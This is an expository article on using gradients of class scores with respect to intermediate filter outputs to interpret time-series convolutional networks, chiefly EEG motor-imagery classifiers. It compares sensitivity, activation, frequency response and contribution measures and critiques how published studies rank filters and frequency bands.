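# Gradient sensitivity of intermediate signals as a way to interpret learned filters in time-series networks

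## Filters, their output signals and class scores

Gradient sensitivity is a measure used to examine neural networks that classify time series. A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as the voltage at a scalp electrode, read 250 times a second, or the sound pressure at a microphone. The network slides short lists of learned weights, called filters or kernels, along the series. Each filter produces a new series, called an intermediate signal (often called a "feature map" in papers). Later layers turn the intermediate signals into one number per class, the class score. The class with the highest score is the network's prediction. The sensitivity of a score to an intermediate signal is the derivative of the score with respect to that signal, which is the rate at which the score would change if the signal changed a little. Researchers average these derivatives over many inputs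 to rank a network's filters, or the frequency bands that the filters pass.

### Convolution as a frequency filter

The sliding operation is convolution. Write x[n] for the n-th measurement and h[0], h[1], …, h[L−1] for the L weights of a filter. The output is

a[n] = h[0]·x[n] + h[1]·x[n−1] + … + h[L−1]·x[n−L+1].

Each output value of a filter is a weighted sum of L neighbouring measurements, and the weights are the same at every position. Most deep-learning software applies the weights in the opposite order from the mathematical definition of convolution, which only mirrors the learned filter.

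A filter with the two weights ½ and ½ averages each value in a series with the one before it. For the series 5, 3, 5, 3, 5, 3, the first complete output is ½·3 + ½·5 = 4, and the whole output is 4, 4, 4, 4, 4. With the weights ½ and −½, the first complete output is ½·3 − ½·5 = −1, and the whole output is −1, 1, −1, 1, −1. The input is the sum of a constant level of 4 and a rapid alternation of size 1. Engineers call the averaging filter a low-pass filter because it keeps the level and removes the alternation, and they call the differencing filter, which does the reverse, a high-pass filter.

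The same holds for frequencies in between. A sine wave that enters a convolution comes out as a sine wave of the same frequency, with a new amplitude and a delay. The factor by which the amplitude changes, taken as a function of frequency, is the magnitude of the filter's frequency response. If f is the frequency in cycles per sample, this factor is the absolute value of

H(f) = h[0] + h[1]·e^(−2πif) + … + h[L−1]·e^(−2πif(L−1)).

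The frequency response is |cos(πf)| for the averaging filter and |sin(πf)| for the differencing filter, where f is the frequency in cycles per sample. At 250 samples per second, a 10 Hz wave has f = 0.04, so the first filter passes 99% of its amplitude and the second 13%. Since any finite series is a sum of sine waves, the frequency response determines what a filter does to every possible input. A band-pass filter has a response near one between two cutoff frequencies and near zero elsewhere. Narrow bands need long filters. At 250 samples per second, 65 weights span 0.26 seconds, which is about one cycle of a 4 Hz wave.

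### EEG bands and imagined movement

Many of the networks in this field classify electroencephalograms (EEG), the electrical brain activity that scalp electrodes record as parallel time series. Neuroscientists divide EEG into frequency bands with Greek names. *A Compact xDAWN-Guided Spatio-Temporal Network with Filter-Bank Convolution for P300 Detection* (2026) describes a network whose first filters are initialized to the delta (1–4 Hz), theta (4–8 Hz), alpha (8–13 Hz), lower beta (13–20 Hz), upper beta (20–30 Hz) and gamma (30–40 Hz) bands. These limits are conventions, and Newson and Thiagarajan (2019) found in a review of 184 studies, *EEG Frequency Bands in Psychiatric Disorders*, that most studies agreed on theta and alpha but that definitions of the other bands varied widely. They trace the use of bands to the limited equipment of the 1930s and 1940s.

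The most common example below is motor imagery, in which a person imagines a movement, such as moving a hand, without making it, and a classifier identifies the movement from the EEG. Movement tasks reliably lower the power of the mu rhythm (8–13 Hz, the alpha range over the motor cortex) and of beta (14–30 Hz) on the side of the head opposite the moving limb (Edelman, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*). Imagined movement of the right hand therefore lowers power around electrode C3, on the left, and imagined movement of the left hand lowers it around C4. Band power remains a strong feature for this task. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, tested large networks pretrained on other EEG recordings. With the networks' weights frozen, none beat a simple classifier that received only the power in five bands.

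### One input on its way to a class score

*Interpretable and lightweight convolutional neural network for EEG decoding* (Borra, Fantozzi and Magosso, 2020) presents a network small enough to trace from input to output. One of its datasets comes from nine people who imagined moving the left hand, the right hand, the feet or the tongue. Each input contains 500 samples from each of 22 electrodes, or two seconds of signal at 250 Hz.

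The first layer has 32 band-pass filters of 65 weights, and each slides along each electrode's series. A filter of this length fits into 500 samples at 436 positions, so the layer outputs 32 × 22 = 704 intermediate signals of 436 values each. An activation is one of these values, at one time and for one input. The second layer combines the electrodes using two spatial filters for each band-pass filter. Each spatial filter computes a weighted sum over the 22 electrodes at every instant, so the layer outputs 64 signals. Because a spatial filter takes in the output of only one band-pass filter, each of the 64 signals still belongs to one frequency band. The network then rescales each signal to a standard range.

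The network then applies a nonlinearity, a fixed function, to each activation separately. Borra and colleagues chose the exponential linear unit (ELU), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces a negative value a with e^a − 1. A pooling step then averages each signal over windows of 109 samples, a little under half a second, with a new window starting every 23 samples.

The ELU needs to come before the pooling because an oscillation averages out to roughly zero over a long window, whatever its amplitude. Pooling alone would therefore erase the mu rhythm. The ELU compresses the negative half of each wave, so a series that alternates between 1 and −1 averages 0.18 after the ELU, and one that alternates between 2 and −2 averages 0.57. The pooled value then rises with the amplitude of the oscillation, and a drop in mu power can affect the class score.

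Pooling leaves 15 values for each of the 64 signals, 960 in all. If p_j[m] is the m-th pooled value of signal j, the score of class c is

S_c = b_c + Σ_j Σ_m w_c[j,m]·p_j[m],

where the weights w and the offset b come from training. The network has 5,508 trainable numbers, and 3,844 of them sit in this last step. The softmax function finally turns the four scores into probabilities that add up to one:

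P_c = exp(S_c) / (exp(S_1) + exp(S_2) + exp(S_3) + exp(S_4)).

The softmax converts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 into probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the second score falls from 1 to 0, the first probability rises to 0.76 even though the first score is unchanged. A probability thus mixes the evidence for one class with the evidence for the others, which is a reason to study the score before the softmax.

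### Derivatives at every layer

A partial derivative is the rate at which a quantity changes when one of the values it depends on changes and the others stay fixed. If the partial derivative of a score with respect to an activation is 0.02, raising that activation by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.002. This approximation holds for small changes.

For the last stages of Borra and colleagues' network the derivative is easy to write down. Let a_j[t] be the activation of signal j at time t, just before the ELU. It affects the score through every pooling window that contains t, so

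∂S_c/∂a_j[t] = ELU′(a_j[t]) · (1/109) · (the sum of w_c[j,m] over the windows m that contain t).

ELU′, the slope of the ELU, is 1 for positive activations and e^a for negative ones. By the chain rule, the formula is the product of the local slopes along the path from the activation to the score. One layer further back, the score's derivative with respect to a band-pass filter's output at one electrode is a sum over that filter's two spatial filters, where each term is this product times the rescaling factor and the spatial weight for that electrode.

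Backpropagation computes these derivatives for a network of any depth. The software first runs the input forward and stores all activations. It then starts at the chosen score, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and works backwards, multiplying by the local slopes of each layer and adding up where paths meet. The calculation for each layer reuses the derivatives of the layer above it, so one backward pass per class score gives the derivative with respect to every activation in every layer. Estimating the same derivatives by changing one activation at a time and rerunning the rest of the network would take 306,944 runs for the first layer's signals alone. Training uses the same procedure but starts from the classification error and continues to the weights, which it then adjusts. The derivatives needed for sensitivity analysis therefore require almost no extra computation.

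### Signals without labels, and two designs that supply them

A derivative with respect to an intermediate signal is of little use unless the reader knows what the signal represents, and in most networks nobody does. Training adjusts each weight to lower the error, and nothing in the procedure restricts a filter to a single frequency band. In *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, Ravanelli and Bengio (2018) plotted the frequency responses of unconstrained filters learned by a speech network and found that some looked noisy and others had several separate passbands. Wilson, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Riemannian Networks for end-to-end EEG decoding* that an unconstrained filter in an EEG network may also become a low-pass filter, a high-pass filter or a notch filter, which removes one narrow band.

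Deeper signals are even harder to interpret because each mixes the outputs of many earlier filters. *Spatiotemporal Convolutions on EEG signal* (2026) needed a second model to check whether convolutional layers had retained band power. It fitted a linear regression from the layers' output signals to the power in narrow bands at each electrode, and found that the layers had retained this information. On one dataset, the regression explained about 80% of the variance in 10–12 Hz power at C3 but less than 60% at 8–10 Hz. At the central electrode Cz, it explained more of the variance in the lower band.

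Ravanelli and Bengio's remedy was the sinc layer, which restricts the first layer to band-pass filters. An ideal band-pass response between f1 and f2 is a low-pass response up to f2 minus a low-pass response up to f1. The inverse Fourier transform, which converts a frequency response back into filter weights, turns that difference into

h[n] = 2f2 sinc(2πf2n) − 2f1 sinc(2πf1n), with sinc(x) = sin(x)/x and sinc(0) = 1.

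Here n counts samples from the middle of the filter, and f1 and f2 are in cycles per sample (hertz divided by the sampling rate). For the mu band sampled at 250 Hz, f1 is 8/250 = 0.032 and f2 is 13/250 = 0.052. The middle weight is then 0.040, and the weight twelve samples away is −0.036. Twelve samples are about half a cycle of a 10.5 Hz wave, so the filter is a short wave at the middle frequency of its band, fading towards both ends.

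Training adjusts only each filter's two cutoffs, so a layer of 80 filters with 100 weights each has 160 trainable numbers instead of 8,000. An ideal filter would be infinitely long, and shortening it causes ripples in the response. Ravanelli and Bengio dampen these by multiplying the weights by a bell-shaped curve, the Hamming window. Short filters still cut off gradually. With 65 weights and a sampling rate of 250 Hz, the response falls off over several hertz, so the learned cutoffs are only approximate. In the speaker-recognition tests, restricting the filters this way did not reduce accuracy. On the TIMIT speech collection, the error rate was 0.85%, compared with 1.65% for the same network with free filters. On a larger collection, the rates were 0.96% and 1.00%. The design is still used, for instance in *SincDPNet* (2026), which recognises bathroom activities from sound.

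The frequency band assigned to a sinc filter can be wrong if the code that builds the filter has an error. Jeon and colleagues found that the 64 sinc filters in their own network, meant to cover 2 to 100 Hz, all acted as low-pass filters with upper edges below 1 Hz. The code had divided by the sampling rate twice, once in the cutoffs and once in the time index. The layer reduced the share of the signal's power in the 8–30 Hz range, which motor imagery affects, from 14% to 0.58%. Benchmark scores did not reveal the error because the faulty layer had improved on the one it replaced. Computing the frequency response of the finished filters would have revealed it and takes only a few lines of code.

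Wavelet layers get their labels from repeated splitting. *Multilevel Wavelet Decomposition Network for Interpretable Time Series Analysis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) passes a series through a low-pass and a high-pass filter, halves the length of both outputs, and repeats the process on the low-frequency output at each level. The averaging and differencing filters from the numerical case above are the simplest such pair. They turn the first two values, 5 and 3, into a low part of 4 and a high part of −1, from which both values can be recovered, since 4 − (−1) = 5 and 4 + (−1) = 3. At 250 samples per second, the high-frequency outputs cover roughly 62 to 125 Hz at the first level, 16 to 31 Hz at the third, which is close to beta, and 8 to 16 Hz at the fourth, which includes alpha.

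Wang and colleagues start with the eight-weight filters of a standard wavelet but let training change every weight, with a penalty for moving far from the initial values. They also apply a nonlinearity at each level. Both changes make the trained network's frequency bands approximate. Khan and Yener, in *Learning filter widths of spectral decompositions with wavelets* (2018), keep the wavelet's shape fixed and train only the width of each filter. They tested the layer on artificial series with three frequency components, where the two classes differed only in whether the frequencies rose or fell over time. The learned widths settled at values matching the true frequencies.

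Some networks use fixed filters in the first layer instead of learning them. *xEEGNet* (2025) assigns one predefined filter to each of seven EEG bands and one scalp map to each filter. This makes the network easier to interpret but may reduce accuracy. *Cortical-SSM* (2025) reports that fixed wavelet features limited accuracy and combines them with freely learned filters.

### From passbands to reliance

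Knowing a filter's passband does not reveal how the rest of the network uses its output. Ravanelli and Bengio deliberately left the strength of each filter to the later layers, so a sinc filter with a clean 8–13 Hz band may feed into weights close to zero. High accuracy also does not show which signals the network relies on. Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, trained networks on motor-imagery recordings that began either when an arrow showed which hand to imagine moving or half a second later. Including the arrow's onset raised one convolutional network's accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on the larger dataset. Its gradients were then largest in the first half second and over the parietal cortex, a pattern that fits the brain's reaction to seeing the arrow much better than it fits imagined movement. The network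 had probably found an easier signal than the one its users cared about. For a network that begins with a bank of filters, the question is which filters the trained network relies on when it assigns an input to a given class.

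## Measuring a filter's influence by the derivative of a class score

To find out which filters a trained network relies on, Borra and colleagues differentiate the class scores with respect to the filters' outputs. They write Y_j for the output of the j-th band-pass filter and z_k for the score of class k before the softmax (S_c in the formulas above). For a given trial, meaning one recording of one movement, the sensitivity of the score to the filter is

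G_jk[e,t] = ∂z_k / ∂Y_j[e,t],

where e is the electrode and t the time. In the motor-imagery network, each filter therefore has 22 × 436 = 9,592 derivatives per trial and class. To rank filters, researchers have to reduce these to a single number, and the way they do it affects the ranking.

### The score as a weighted sum

Borra and colleagues justify the measure with a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function by the straight line that touches it at one point. Let Y_j⁰ be the output that filter j produces for the trial. For any output Y_j close to it,

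z_k(Y_j) ≈ z_k(Y_j⁰) + Σ_e Σ_t G_jk[e,t] · (Y_j[e,t] − Y_j⁰[e,t]).

The terms without Y_j add up to a constant b, which leaves

z_k(Y_j) ≈ b + Σ_e Σ_t G_jk[e,t] · Y_j[e,t].

If the outputs of the other 31 filters stay fixed, the score near this trial behaves like a weighted sum of this filter's output values, with the derivatives as the weights. Changing a value with a large positive or negative weight changes the score a lot. The weights differ between trials because the ELU is nonlinear, so ranking the filters requires an average over many trials. One trial would be enough if the whole network were linear, because the weights would then be the same for every trial.

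The approximation gets worse as the change grows. For example, if a score is 2·ELU(a) and the activation a is −1, the slope is 2·e^(−1) ≈ 0.74. Raising a by 0.1 increases the score by 0.077, close to the linear estimate of 0.074. Raising a by 2 increases the score by 3.26, but the linear estimate is only 1.47, because the ELU gets steeper as a rises toward 0. Removing a filter is usually a large change, and researchers later applied DeepLIFT, a method designed for large changes, to the same network.

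### Three derivatives that are easy to confuse

Papers on time-series networks use words such as "saliency", "influence" and "importance" for several different derivatives.

| Derivative | What it measures | Common name |
|---|---|---|
| ∂z_k/∂x | Change in a class score when one input measurement changes | Saliency map |
| ∂Y_j/∂x | Change in a filter's output when one input measurement changes | Per-filter saliency |
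| ∂z_k/∂Y_j | Change in a class score when one value of a filter's output changes | Sensitivity, filter influence |

Saliency maps come from image classification, and Borra and colleagues say they followed the 2013 work of Simonyan and colleagues on images. A recent time-series example is *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025), which computes a value for each measurement in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It uses guided backpropagation, which changes the chain rule at every ReLU (a nonlinearity that replaces negative values with zero) by also setting negative gradients to zero. The result is no longer the derivative of the score, so the Taylor argument does not apply to it.

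Per-filter saliency is a poor guide to a filter's role in classification because it does not involve the class score. In the first layer, it does not even depend on the input, because the derivative of Y_j[e,t] with respect to the measurement x_e[n] is h_j[t−n], one of the filter's weights. Per-filter saliency becomes informative in deeper layers, where it marks the part of a series to which a filter reacts.

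*TSViz* (Siddiqui, Mercier and colleagues, 2018), a visualization tool for time-series networks, computes both kinds of filter derivative. It displays per-filter saliency on top of each filter's output. To measure a filter's influence, it differentiates the network's output with respect to the filter's output and sums the absolute values. Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in their review of such methods, *Sequential Interpretability*, confuse the two when they write that TSViz visualizes filter importance by computing the gradient of each filter's output with respect to the input.

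The chain rule connects all three derivatives. For a first layer whose filters have L weights each,

∂z_k/∂x_e[n] = Σ_j Σ_l h_j[l] · G_jk[e, n+l], with l running from 0 to L−1.

A single measurement affects L consecutive output values of every filter, and the derivative of the class score with respect to that measurement is the sum of all these effects. A saliency map over the input therefore doesn't show which filter an effect came through. The map can also be near zero where two filters with overlapping passbands change the score in opposite directions, even though the score is sensitive to each of them.

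### Differentiating before or after the softmax

Siddiqui and colleagues differentiate the network's final output, which for a classifier is a probability. They point out that the measured influence of every filter then disappears when the network is fully confident. The slope of a class probability P_k with respect to its own score is P_k·(1 − P_k), which is 0.24 at a probability of 0.6, 0.0099 at 0.99 and zero at 1. They suggest dividing the scores by a number slightly above 1 before the softmax, which keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1.

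Borra and colleagues avoid the problem by differentiating the score itself. The score has a drawback of its own, which becomes visible in the derivative of the probability with respect to a filter's output:

∂P_k/∂Y_j = P_k · (∂z_k/∂Y_j − Σ_m P_m · ∂z_m/∂Y_j).

The sum over m is the average sensitivity of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. If a change in a filter's output raises all four scores by the same amount, the bracket is zero and the prediction doesn't change, yet each score appears sensitive to the filter. The derivative of the difference between two scores, such as left hand minus right hand, would avoid both problems, because the probabilities depend only on such differences.

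### One number per filter and class

Borra and colleagues call their procedure temporal sensitivity analysis, because it concerns the filters that run along the time axis. They apply it to test trials, which the network did not see in training. For a trial of class k, they compute the derivatives of the score z_k with respect to the outputs of the 32 band-pass filters. For each filter, they take the absolute value of every derivative and average over electrodes and time, which gives one number per filter and trial. They then average over the trials that belong to class k:

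g_jk = (1/M_k) · Σ_i (mean over e and t of |G_jk[e,t]| in trial i),

where M_k is the number of test trials of class k. In the motor-imagery data M_k is 72, so the analysis condenses about 88 million derivatives per person into a table of 32 filters by 4 classes. The left-hand column contains only derivatives of the left-hand score in left-hand trials. How the other three scores react in those trials does not enter the table, although a filter could also help the network by lowering them.

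Next, Borra and colleagues divide all 128 numbers by the largest, so that the top value is 1. This makes filters and classes easy to compare within one person's network, but it removes the overall scale of the derivatives, so a value of 0.5 may stand for very different derivatives in two networks.

To rank frequency bands, Borra and colleagues assign each filter to a band by its centre frequency, halfway between its two cutoffs, and average the normalized values within each band. The bands are theta (4–8 Hz), alpha (8–12 Hz), beta (12–30 Hz), low gamma (30–50 Hz) and high gamma (50–125 Hz). Averaging can understate a band's influence when filters duplicate each other. Suppose the only filter in the alpha band passes a 10 Hz signal that the network uses, and has a sensitivity of 0.8. If training had instead produced two identical filters, each contributing half as much, each would have a sensitivity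 of 0.4 and the band average would halve, although the score would depend on the 10 Hz signal exactly as before. Near-duplicates are plausible in the motor-imagery network, as Borra and colleagues note in another context, because its 32 filters share the narrow range from 4 to 38 Hz.

For a ranking of single filters, they add a step that favours filters specific to one class. Each normalized value is multiplied by

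γ_jk = 3·g_jk / (the sum of g_jm over the other three classes m),

which is the filter's value for class k divided by its average for the other classes. For a filter with the values 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, γ is 3·0.9/0.9 = 3 for the class with the high value and 3·0.3/1.5 = 0.6 for each of the others. The rescaled values are 2.7 and 0.18, so a ratio of 3 to 1 has become 15 to 1. If all four values are equal, γ is 1 for every class and nothing changes.

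Borra and colleagues then take the two most sensitive bands for each class and select up to two filters per band, choosing those with the highest rescaled values among the filters with γ above 1. They draw scalp maps of the spatial weights associated with these filters. The threshold is lenient. In the data on executed movements, filter 26 was the only high-gamma filter to pass it for the right hand, even though they list it among the filters with very similar gradients for all classes.

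Because γ uses absolute values, it also doesn't show whether a filter raises or lowers a class score. For example, one filter's output might raise two of the four scores and lower the other two, all at the same rate, while a second filter's output raises all four at that rate. Both filters get γ = 1 for every class, even though the first filter's output separates one pair of classes from the other and small changes in the second's leave the prediction unchanged.

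### Band rankings and the evidence for them

Borra and colleagues trained a separate network for each person. In one dataset, 14 people tapped the fingers of their right or left hand, clenched their toes or rested, and the networks classified 91.2% of the test trials correctly on average. In the other, nine people imagined movements, and the average accuracy was 72.8%. Chance accuracy was 25% for both. The gradient results cover one representative person per dataset, whose networks were 95.6% and 86.1% accurate, both above the average for their dataset.

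For the person who executed movements, high gamma had the highest sensitivity in all four classes, followed by beta for the two hands and low gamma for the feet and rest. For the person who imagined movements, beta was important in every class. Alpha was also important for the hands (more so for the left), as was low gamma for the tongue and feet. In that dataset, low gamma covers only 30 to 38 Hz because Borra and colleagues had filtered out everything higher.

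Borra and colleagues checked these rankings against earlier physiology. Seven of the ten high-gamma filters in the first person's network lay between 60 and 90 Hz, a range in which earlier recordings had found increased activity during movement. Some scalp maps of filters selected for a hand had their largest weights on the opposite side of the head, near C3 or C4, as expected for hand movements. These matches are good evidence that the networks used brain activity and not, say, eye movements, but weak evidence for the order of the bands. Borra and colleagues state at the outset that alpha, beta and gamma activity all change with movement, so of their five bands, only theta would have been surprising at the top of the ranking.

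They did not remove highly ranked filters to see whether accuracy fell. They did train smaller networks, and accuracy dropped by about 2 percentage points with 16 filters and 4 with 8. Those results help show how many filters a network needs, but not which of the 32 matter most.

Wang and colleagues had used a similar measure two years earlier to compare the levels of their wavelet network. For a network M with the prediction p = M(x), they define the sensitivity to the i-th value of the input, and the importance of that value, as

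S(x_i) = |∂M/∂x_i| and I(x_i) = (1/J) · Σ_j S(x_i in series j),

where the sum runs over J training series. For an intermediate signal a, they write the network as M(a(x)) and define in the same way

S_a(x) = |∂M/∂a| and I(a) = (1/J) · Σ_j S_a(series j).

Unlike Borra and colleagues, they do not average over time, so each wavelet level gets a coloured strip that shows when its values matter. They also pool all classes and differentiate the prediction after the softmax. This scales the derivative by P·(1 − P), so the averages mostly reflect the uncertain cases. A training series that the network classifies with a probability of 0.99 counts about a twenty-fourth as much as one at 0.6.

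Wang and colleagues analysed two networks. One forecast the number of users at mobile-phone base stations in the city of Wuxi from counts taken every five minutes. Its low-frequency levels were the most important, and within them recent values mattered more than old ones. The other classified ECGs from the public ECGFiveDays dataset, and its high-frequency levels mattered most. Importance along the time axis peaked at about positions 100 to 110, near the T-wave, the part of the heartbeat in which the heart muscle recovers for the next contraction.

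They explain both results after the fact. Slow components follow the daily trend of human activity, which helps with forecasting. They argue that the slow components of ECGs look alike in everyone, so the signs of heart disease must lie in fast fluctuations, and that abnormal T-waves can indicate disease. The second explanation is doubtful, because the two classes in ECGFiveDays are recordings of a single patient made on two dates five days apart. The network may well have used the T-wave to distinguish the two dates rather than to detect disease.

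The comparison between levels is also biased toward low frequencies. Because each level halves the length of the signal, one value at the third level summarizes about eight input samples, while one at the first level summarizes only about two. Changing a single value at a deep level therefore tends to move the prediction more, whatever the network has learned. This bias may account for part of the forecasting result. The ECG result is more convincing because it runs against the bias. Wang and colleagues report no experiment in which they removed a level and measured the loss.

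Siddiqui and colleagues ran a removal test on a network that forecast internet traffic from 50 time steps. They averaged each filter's influence over the training data. Then, in each of the three convolutional layers, they set the weights of the most and the least influential filter to zero, one filter at a time and without retraining. Removing the most influential filter multiplied the squared forecasting error by 3.2 in the first layer, 4.8 in the second and 81 in the third. Removing the least influential one raised the error by 0.05% in the first layer and left it unchanged to six decimal places in the other two.

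These large differences show that the measure can separate a crucial filter from a useless one, but the test covers only the two ends of each ranking. An error that stays exactly the same suggests that the removed filter's output was zero for every input, and almost any measure of importance would rank such a filter last. The test leaves open whether the order in the middle of the ranking is right and whether a simpler ranking, for instance by average activation, would have picked the same filters. Siddiqui and colleagues themselves describe explanations from first-order gradients as unstable because of noise.

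*MCFANet* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) continues the practice with little change, using a network for the same nine-person motor-imagery dataset. Fixed filters first split each recording into six 4 Hz bands, from 8–12 Hz to 28–32 Hz. Within each band, a standard statistical method called common spatial patterns combines the electrodes into signals whose power differs as much as possible between one class and the rest. The network receives 48 such signals, each with a known band and class. These signals are formally the network's input, so the derivative is ∂z_k/∂x, where x is already sorted by frequency.

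Zhao and colleagues differentiate the target class score with respect to each signal, average the absolute values over time and group the results by band. The 8–12 Hz band ranked highest for seven of the nine people. If the six bands were equally likely to rank highest, each would do so for one or two people. This result is more secure than a ranking for a single person, and the band labels do not depend on training. However, a bias shared by all nine people would produce the same agreement, and the scores depend on the amplitude of each band's signal as well as on how the network uses it.

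This result is hard to compare with that of Borra and colleagues, who found beta important for every class in one of the same nine people. Their beta band is 18 Hz wide, and Zhao and colleagues split most of that range into four or five parts. Borra and colleagues also used recordings from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds after the cue, whereas Zhao and colleagues started when the cue appeared. Trocellier and colleagues found that networks can exploit the brain's response to such a cue, so some of the 8–12 Hz sensitivity may come from seeing the instruction rather than imagining the movement. Zhao and colleagues consider their finding expected, given what physiologists know about the mu rhythm, and did not test it by removing a band. They also analysed only one trained network per person, the one whose accuracy was closest to that person's average.

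### Gradients at the input, sorted by frequency

Researchers can analyze a network by frequency, even if it has no band-pass filters, by differentiating the score with respect to the raw input and applying ordinary signal processing to the derivatives. Muckenhirn, Abrol and colleagues introduced this approach for speech networks in *Gradient-based spectral visualization of CNNs using raw waveforms* (2018), and the conference version followed as *Understanding and Visualizing Raw Waveform-based CNNs* (2019). They compute one derivative for each sample of a recording, call the result a relevance signal and study its spectrum. They applied the method to one network that recognizes speech sounds and another that identifies speakers. *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms* (2021) notes that such relevance maps can be used to analyze acoustic properties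 such as the pitch of the voice and the resonances of the vocal tract, but that they concern the input and do not reveal what each layer encodes.

Another option is to differentiate with respect to the frequency components themselves. If the input contains a sine wave A·sin(2πfn + φ), the chain rule gives the derivative of a score z with respect to its amplitude A:

∂z/∂A = Σ_n (∂z/∂x[n]) · sin(2πfn + φ).

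A positive value means that a stronger wave at this frequency raises the score.

Ndir, Schirrmeister and Ball (2025), in *EEG-CLIP*, computed gradients in the frequency domain for a network without fixed classes. They trained it to match EEG recordings with their medical reports. One part of the network converts a recording into a list of 64 numbers, another part does the same for a text, and the similarity of the two lists measures how well the recording and text match. Ndir and colleagues differentiated this similarity with respect to the frequency components of the recording and averaged the gradients over the validation data.

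For the text "This is a normal recording", the gradient had a positive peak at 8–9 Hz, in the alpha range. Ndir and colleagues infer that the network identifies healthy recordings by stronger alpha activity. Other texts allowed a small test because they included the expected frequency and location. A text about 20 Hz beta spindles (short bursts) in central regions gave a peak near 20 Hz at the central electrodes C3, Cz and C4. One about 6 Hz sharp waves in the left temporal region gave a peak near 6 Hz at the left temporal electrodes. A ranking of bands for "left hand" can't be checked this way because the class name contains no frequency. The researchers still call their evidence preliminary and want clinical experts to validate it.

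Input gradients and filter sensitivities can differ for the same frequency band. By the chain rule, the input gradient at 10 Hz is the sum of all the filters' gradients at 10 Hz, each multiplied by that filter's response at 10 Hz, so it describes the whole network at that frequency. A researcher choosing which filters to inspect or remove needs the values g_jk, which describe single filters.

### What absolute values and averages remove

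Absolute values discard the direction of an effect. A plain average would lose it too, because an oscillation grows when its peaks rise and its troughs fall, so the derivatives at peaks and troughs can cancel. Suppose a filter's output is 1, −1, 1, −1 and the derivatives of the left-hand score are 0.02, −0.02, 0.02, −0.02. If the oscillation grows by 10%, the score rises by 4 · 0.1 · 0.02 = 0.008. If the signs of the derivatives are reversed, the score falls by 0.008. In both cases, the plain average of the derivatives is zero and the average absolute value is 0.02. The band ranking may therefore fail to distinguish a sound network, which should raise the left-hand score when mu power near C4 drops, from one that learned the opposite.

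The average absolute value also includes sensitivity to changes that a filter cannot produce. If the derivatives in the example were 0.02 at all four times, a larger oscillation would leave the score unchanged, and only a shift of the whole signal up or down would affect it. A band-pass filter removes constant levels, so its output never shifts in this way, but the average absolute value would still be 0.02.

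This happens in the network of Borra and colleagues because the slope of the ELU is always positive. If a signal alternates between 1 and −1 just before the ELU, the slopes are 1 and 0.37, which average 0.68. Shifting the signal up by 0.1 raises the pooled value by about 0.07, while enlarging the alternation by 0.1 raises it by only about 0.03. The average absolute derivative corresponds to the effect of the shift, although the size of the oscillation carries the information about movement. Linear steps connect the band-pass filters to the ELU, so their sensitivities contain the same mixture.

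Averaging over electrodes, time and trials hides where and when a filter matters. A derivative of 0.11 at C3 and C4 and zero at the other 20 electrodes has the same mean as a derivative of 0.01 everywhere, but the first pattern fits hand movements far better. Borra and colleagues recover some of the spatial information from the scalp maps of the selected filters. Averaging over trials gives the same result for a filter with a moderate effect in every trial and one with ten times that effect in a tenth of the trials. Siddiqui and colleagues found such specialized filters in their networks, where most filters contributed nothing to a given prediction and the inactive ones changed from input to input. For the traffic network, they plot each filter's minimum, maximum and mean influence across the training data.

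## How sensitivity differs from a filter's shape, its activation and its contribution

A filter can have a clean passband, a strong output or a large derivative without the other two, yet papers cite each as a sign that the filter matters. A fourth quantity, gradient times activation, estimates the filter's contribution, which is the part of a class score that comes from the filter's output. In the table, Y_j is the output of filter j and z_k is the score of class k.

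| Quantity | How to compute it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency response | Magnitude of H_j(f) | Which frequencies the filter passes |
| Activation | Average absolute value of Y_j | How much signal at those frequencies a trial contains |
| Sensitivity | Average absolute value of ∂z_k/∂Y_j | How much the score would change if the output changed by one unit |
| Contribution | Sum over e and t of Y_j[e,t] · ∂z_k/∂Y_j[e,t] | How much the output adds to the score |

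The frequency response depends only on the filter's weights. The activation also depends on the recording, and the sensitivity and contribution depend on the later layers as well. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, also distinguish sensitivity from contribution, but for input measurements. They treat the absolute gradient as a measurement's importance and the gradient times the measurement as its attribution.

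### Two filters and one score

Suppose a network has an alpha filter and a beta filter, each with a response of about 1 in its passband. In one trial, the alpha output is 10, the beta output is 0.5, and the score is

z = 0.1·a_α + 4·a_β = 1 + 2 = 3.

The frequency responses do not rank the filters. The alpha filter has the higher activation (10 against 0.5), but the beta filter has the higher sensitivity (4 against 0.1). The contributions are 1 for alpha and 2 for beta. Ablation, which here means setting one filter's output to zero, confirms these contributions. The score falls from 3 to 2 without alpha and to 1 without beta.

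A real filter's output oscillates, so its contribution is a sum of many products of output values and their derivatives, and the signs of these products affect the total. If the whole output grows by 1%, the score changes by about 1% of the contribution. In the earlier example, the output was 1, −1, 1, −1 and the average absolute derivative was 0.02 in every case. The contribution is 0.08 if a stronger oscillation raises the score, −0.08 if it lowers the score and zero if it has no effect.

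Sensitivity is still the better measure for changes that are absent from the data. If the recordings contain no 50 Hz hum from the power supply, a filter tuned to 50 Hz has almost no output and almost no contribution. But if its sensitivity is high, hum in a future recording could change the prediction.

Contribution can also undervalue the absence of a signal as evidence. Imagining a left-hand movement lowers mu power near C4. Suppose the left-hand score falls by 1 for each unit of that power, and the power averages 2 over all trials but is 0.2 in one left-hand trial. The contribution in that trial is −0.2, which looks like weak evidence against the left hand, although the score is 1.8 higher than it would be at average mu power. Subtracting the average contribution over all trials, −2, corrects this by giving 1.8.

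Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, compared several measures on an image classifier with 5,484 filters. For each of 100 images, they selected the ten highest-ranked filters under each measure, removed them one at a time and recorded the drop in the predicted class's score. Activation had a correlation of 0.07 with this drop, and gradient times activation had a correlation of 0.92. The gradient alone, averaged over a series of images between a blank one and the real one, had a correlation of 0.49.

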